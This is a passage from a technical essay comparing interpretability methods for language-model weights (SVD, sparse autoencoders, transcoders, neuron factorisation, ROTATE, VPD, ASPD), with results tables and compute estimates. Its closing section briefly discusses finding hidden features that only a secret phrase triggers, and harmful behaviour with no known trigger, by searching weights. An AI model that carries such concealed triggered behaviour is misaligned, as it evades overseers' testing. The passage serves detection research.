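Another known problem is feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, a broad entry can split into several narrow ones, because narrow entries allow a sparser description. At the extreme, a transcoder could have one entry for every training example. When Braun and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of entries in use grew, and they concluded that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

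SAE features also have a mixed record in tests that intervene on the model. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, 2025) point to several studies in which SAEs did no better than other units of analysis in such tests. They suggest this is partly because an SAE learns its directions from scratch, without any link to the parts of the model that produce them.

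### Groups of neurons

Their alternative, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, starts from the hidden units. They record the MLP's hidden values on n tokens as the columns of an m × n matrix A and look for two smaller matrices with

A ≈ ZY, where no entry of Y is negative

Each of the k columns of Z is a pattern over hidden units, and Y gives the strength of each pattern on each token. The algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error and keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z. Multiplying a column z by the down projection gives a direction W_down z in the residual stream. The entries of z show which neurons produce the direction, and Y shows which tokens it came from.

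Without the restriction on Y, one could mix the columns of Z freely and undo the mixing in Y. The restriction rules out most of these mixtures because a pattern can't have a negative strength that cancels another pattern.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 patterns per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. A language model described each pattern from the texts that activated it most, then wrote new sentences, some that fit the description and some that did not. More than 75% of the patterns responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. The patterns did about as well as features from large public SAEs and better than features from SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

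The steering test amplified each feature after the prompt "I think that" and used a language model to rate the continuations for how well they expressed the intended concept and for fluency. The factorisation beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept.

The comparison with public SAEs is a little uneven. It used all 100 features from the factorisation, which had to cover the most common patterns, but a random 100 from each much larger SAE dictionary. Many features in those dictionaries may be too narrow to express after such a short prompt. The SAEs of matching size are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than the factorisation. The method's main limit is scale, since the paper tests no more than a few hundred features per layer.

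One experiment shows a kind of structure that the SVD would handle badly. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week all shared some neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores of the other days by between −1.7 and 0.6.

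Suppose a down projection wrote the seven days of the week along unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Its top write direction would lie along their sum, with a singular value of 2, and would represent "day of the week". The other six singular values would all be 0.71, so the SVD would determine only the six-dimensional space in which the days differ, not a direction for a particular day such as Thursday.

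### Splitting a neuron through the vocabulary

The method of Avrahamy and colleagues, called ROTATE, is the closest alternative to the SVD in the data it needs, since it also finds its directions without running the model. It takes the weight vector w of one neuron and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards extreme token scores, and the second keeps v close to w. After finding one such vector, or "vocabulary channel", the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Without masking, repeated searches kept finding the same direction.

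The paper compares channels with the public SAE entries that align best with the same neuron. For both, the table gives the share of descriptions that passed the paper's faithfulness test, which uses generated texts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| SAE entries, same description method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
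| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The SAEs were trained to describe the residual stream rather than individual neurons, so this result suggests that channels explain a neuron better but does not show that they are better features of the model overall. Another weight-based method, independent component analysis of the token embeddings closest to the neuron, scored only 25% in a small test on Gemma.

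The channels depend only slightly on the random starting point. Across four runs on 50 neurons, matched channels had an average cosine of 0.9. Channels of the same neuron are much further from perpendicular than random directions are. With the best settings from the paper's search, two channels of the same neuron had an average absolute cosine of 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in Gemma's residual stream.

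In a sample of 20 gate neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues found that 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's own vocabulary projection. They take this as evidence that channels reveal what a direct projection misses. But the median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to what randomly chosen tokens would give. Many of these tokens may therefore have little to do with the neuron, although the faithfulness scores show that a good share of the channels do describe its behaviour.

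ROTATE has two advantages over the SVD in a gated MLP. A neuron's gate row, up row and down column belong together, so channels found on the reading side connect to those on the writing side without any guess about pairing. The free scale between the up row and down column also doesn't affect the results, because kurtosis and cosine don't depend on length. Its main disadvantage is that it can only find directions with a clear token list. According to the paper, it would miss functions such as position and the regulation of the model's confidence.

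### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition keeps the SVD's basic form, a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Training favors sets of terms in which only a few are necessary on any one input. This ties each term to a part of the computation that the model can use or leave out.

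The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), split a network's entire set of weights into components that were each as large as the network, so storing many of them took a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) needs less memory because it uses rank-one pieces of single matrices. It tests which pieces are unnecessary by weakening them in random combinations. According to Braun and colleagues, researchers had applied it to toy models and to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a full language model.

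Their own version adds adversarial tests, and its name is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). A separate network estimates, for every term and token, a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each term by a mask value that can be anything from g to 1. A term with an importance of 1 stays fully on, and one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. The loss has five parts:

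- the change in the model's predictions under random masks
- the change under masks chosen to do as much damage as possible
- the total causal importance
- an extra penalty on terms that are important on many tokens
- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the terms

Testing arbitrary combinations discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition contained ten similar terms for one job and marked a different one as important on each input, a mask could switch on all ten at once and make the output far too large.

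Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 terms, of which 9,972 stayed in use and an average of 205 were important on each token. Allowing more terms did not increase the number in use.

The SVD of the same matrices would give 18,432 triples, almost twice as many as VPD. So for this model as a whole, VPD's advantage has to come from choosing better directions and identifying the few that matter on each token, not from having more directions. VPD may still use more than 768 directions for individual matrices.

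Keeping only the VPD terms with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, but it was no longer better when all methods had the same objective. A language model rated VPD's terms about as coherent as transcoder entries, provided that cases with an importance below 0.1 were excluded.

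In the adversarial test, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks but 25.3 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant terms still destroyed the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues note that complete robustness might not be desirable. The model's MLP has no gate, so their results don't yet cover the gated MLPs in Llama or Gemma.

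### Using activations to choose the terms

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine the right decomposition. A matrix can be split exactly into rank-one terms in many ways, and nothing in the matrix indicates which splits match what the model does on real text.

The toy gate projection with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) illustrates the point. Besides its SVD, it has a split by columns:

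```
| 3  0 |     | 3  0 |     | 0  0 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4  0 |  +  | 0  5 |
```

If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the column split needs one term per input, while the SVD needs two. If every input lies along (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), the SVD needs one term and the column split needs two. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which split needs fewer terms without looking at the inputs.

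Ideally, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) would measure how removing each weight component changes each activation feature, and would reward components that affect few features. With 36,864 components and 36,864 features for Gemma-2-2B, that would mean measuring about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by tying each component to one feature from the start.

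An encoder like that of an SAE reads the residual stream vector r and produces a sparse list of feature strengths a₁, a₂, …. If a_c is positive, component c is on (g_c = 1), and otherwise it is off (g_c = 0). For an input x to the matrix, the method predicts the output as

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

and training minimises

|y − ŷ|² + |r − r̂|²

with each error scaled by the variance of its target. Here y is the matrix's true output and r̂ is the residual stream vector rebuilt from the same feature strengths. The first term makes the active components reproduce what the matrix does, and the second makes their on-off pattern describe what the residual stream represents. For the down projection, x is the vector of hidden values, and r comes from just before the MLP.

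The paper tests one matrix in each of three models, with 2 billion tokens of training and about 32 active components per token. In the intruder test, a language model receives five passages, four that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.20. The table gives the results for the down projection in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

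| Method | Intruder score | Token overlap between components | Matching score | Editing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| VPD with a local output loss | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The matching score measures whether a component has the same meaning as the output feature it affects most, according to a separately trained SAE; random pairs score zero. The editing ratio measures how selectively one target feature changes when components are deleted, compared with deleting the same number of random components. ASPD also scored well on an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, where it got 0.57 on the intruder test and VPD got 0.22.

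The intruder score is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems, because it depends only on when a component is active, which the encoder determines in ASPD. An encoder trained to describe the residual stream should have coherent activations, whatever vectors u and v the method attaches to them. The other two scores measure what the components write. ASPD is clearly better than VPD on those scores for this matrix, but no better than the transcoder, which has a similar matching score and a higher editing ratio.

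ASPD also has no loss that requires its components to sum to the original matrix, W. Deleting a singular triple removes a term that is exactly part of W, but subtracting an ASPD component removes a learned vector pair that may match W only on inputs that activate it.

The VPD scores come from Cao and colleagues' training runs on single matrices, while Braun and colleagues trained on all their model's matrices together. Cao and colleagues repeated the intruder test with VPD's activity thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, and VPD stayed near chance in the larger models. This is reasonable evidence that VPD doesn't yet scale well in this form, though a run by its developers might do better.

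In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. In layer 7, an MLP input component for the broadcasters NBC, ABC and Fox interacted most strongly with an output component for news in general. This interaction connects a property the layer reads to one it writes, which the singular triples of a single matrix fail to do. However, the interaction is one selected example.

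### Comparing the methods

The table uses Gemma-2-2B's down projection where possible. Only the SVD's directions are perpendicular.

| Method | Text needed to find directions | Number of directions | Used on each token | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | none | 2,304 | nearly all | what one matrix reads and writes most strongly |
| SAE | 500 million tokens in Cao and colleagues' runs | 36,864 | about 32 | what the activations represent |
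| Transcoder | 2 billion tokens in the same paper | 36,864 | about 32 | an approximate version of the input-output map |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | a sample of text | 100–400 | varies | which neurons act together |
| Vocabulary channels | none | 50 per neuron, or 460,800 | all channels of each active neuron | which token themes a neuron combines |
| VPD (four-layer model) | a training run | 9,972 in 24 matrices | 205 in 24 matrices | which parts of the weights are necessary |
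| ASPD | 2 billion tokens | 36,864 | about 32 | which parts of the weights go with which features |

A standard SVD of this matrix takes about 540 billion operations, while running the model up to layer 13 on 2 billion tokens and training the ASPD components takes, by a rough count, over ten million times as many. This fits Xue and Andrzejak's claim that the SVD is much faster than SAEs, but the gap matters less for models with public SAEs, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Avrahamy and colleagues report 3.8 GPU-hours for all the neurons in one Gemma layer. Their other timing figure, 11 minutes to find one channel for each of 5,000 neurons, implies about 17 hours for a single set of weight vectors, so it is unclear how much compute their method needs.

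None of these figures shows whether singular directions make better or worse features than directions learned from activations. Cao and colleagues call earlier SVD work limited in interpretability but don't include it among the four methods they test. Braun and colleagues compare VPD with transcoders, and Avrahamy and colleagues use SAE entries, repeated token lists and independent component analysis. Shafran and colleagues leave out principal component analysis because earlier studies found it weaker than SAEs in causal tests. But principal component analysis was applied to activations, so that result doesn't establish how singular directions of weights compare with SAEs. Scores from separate papers aren't comparable because the models, layers and definitions of "active" differ.

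Adding the SVD to the intruder test would be easy. For each token, one could treat the 32 triples with the largest contributions as active, keep positive and negative readings separate, and give the passages to the same judge. This would require running the model on some text but no training.

### The case for the weights

A learned dictionary depends on the text used to train it. If a feature appears once in 10 million tokens, a training run of 500 million tokens contains about 50 examples, which may be too few for the dictionary to learn a separate entry for it. If only a secret phrase activates the feature and the phrase never occurs in the text, the activations contain no trace of the feature, even though the weights contain the mechanism that responds to the phrase.

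The SVD may not reveal a feature that the data never triggers, because learned structure can have singular values within the range expected from a random matrix or be spread over many singular triples. Weight-based methods can find such features, but this does not mean they usually do.

Training a dictionary also starts from random values, so two runs may end with different dictionaries. A feature found in only one run may reflect that run more than the model. The SVD has no random start, but some of its directions are also arbitrary because the scale of the hidden units is free and some singular values are nearly equal.

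Reconstruction error is a weaker argument for singular-value directions. All the singular triples together reproduce the weight matrix exactly, but nobody can explain 2,304 directions at once. A short list of triples leaves an error, as a sparse dictionary does. Data-weighted SVD reduces the error for a given number of triples, but it makes the directions depend on text again.

### A worked choice

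The SVD suits a quick first look at what a newly released model's layers contain when there are no public SAEs for it. For a gated model the size of Llama 3 8B, one can decompose all 96 MLP matrices and have a language model label about 30 directions from each by the end of the day, with shuffled matrices and rotated directions as controls.

The result would suggest which topics to study more closely. For example, if several late layers have directions for chemical names, chemistry texts are a sensible choice. Readers could conclude very little from the absence of such directions, since the topic may be spread over many triples or appear only in triples ranked below the thirtieth.

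Suppose Gemma-2-2B gives the wrong answer when asked which day comes before Thursday, and we want to explain this one mistake. The weekday example suggests that singular directions may fail to separate the days, and relevant text is easy to write. It therefore makes more sense to start with the public SAEs, or to factorise the hidden activations on a few thousand sentences about days. Removing the candidate features on the failing prompts, with controls of equal energy, would then show which of them contribute to the error.

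If the goal is also to correct the weights, parameter decomposition of the matrix involved might be worth the compute needed for training. The top singular triples of that matrix, and random rotations of them, would be baselines for the edit that take little compute. But if someone suspects a harmful behaviour and can't find any prompt that triggers it, there are no relevant activations to learn from, so searching the weights is the better place to start.
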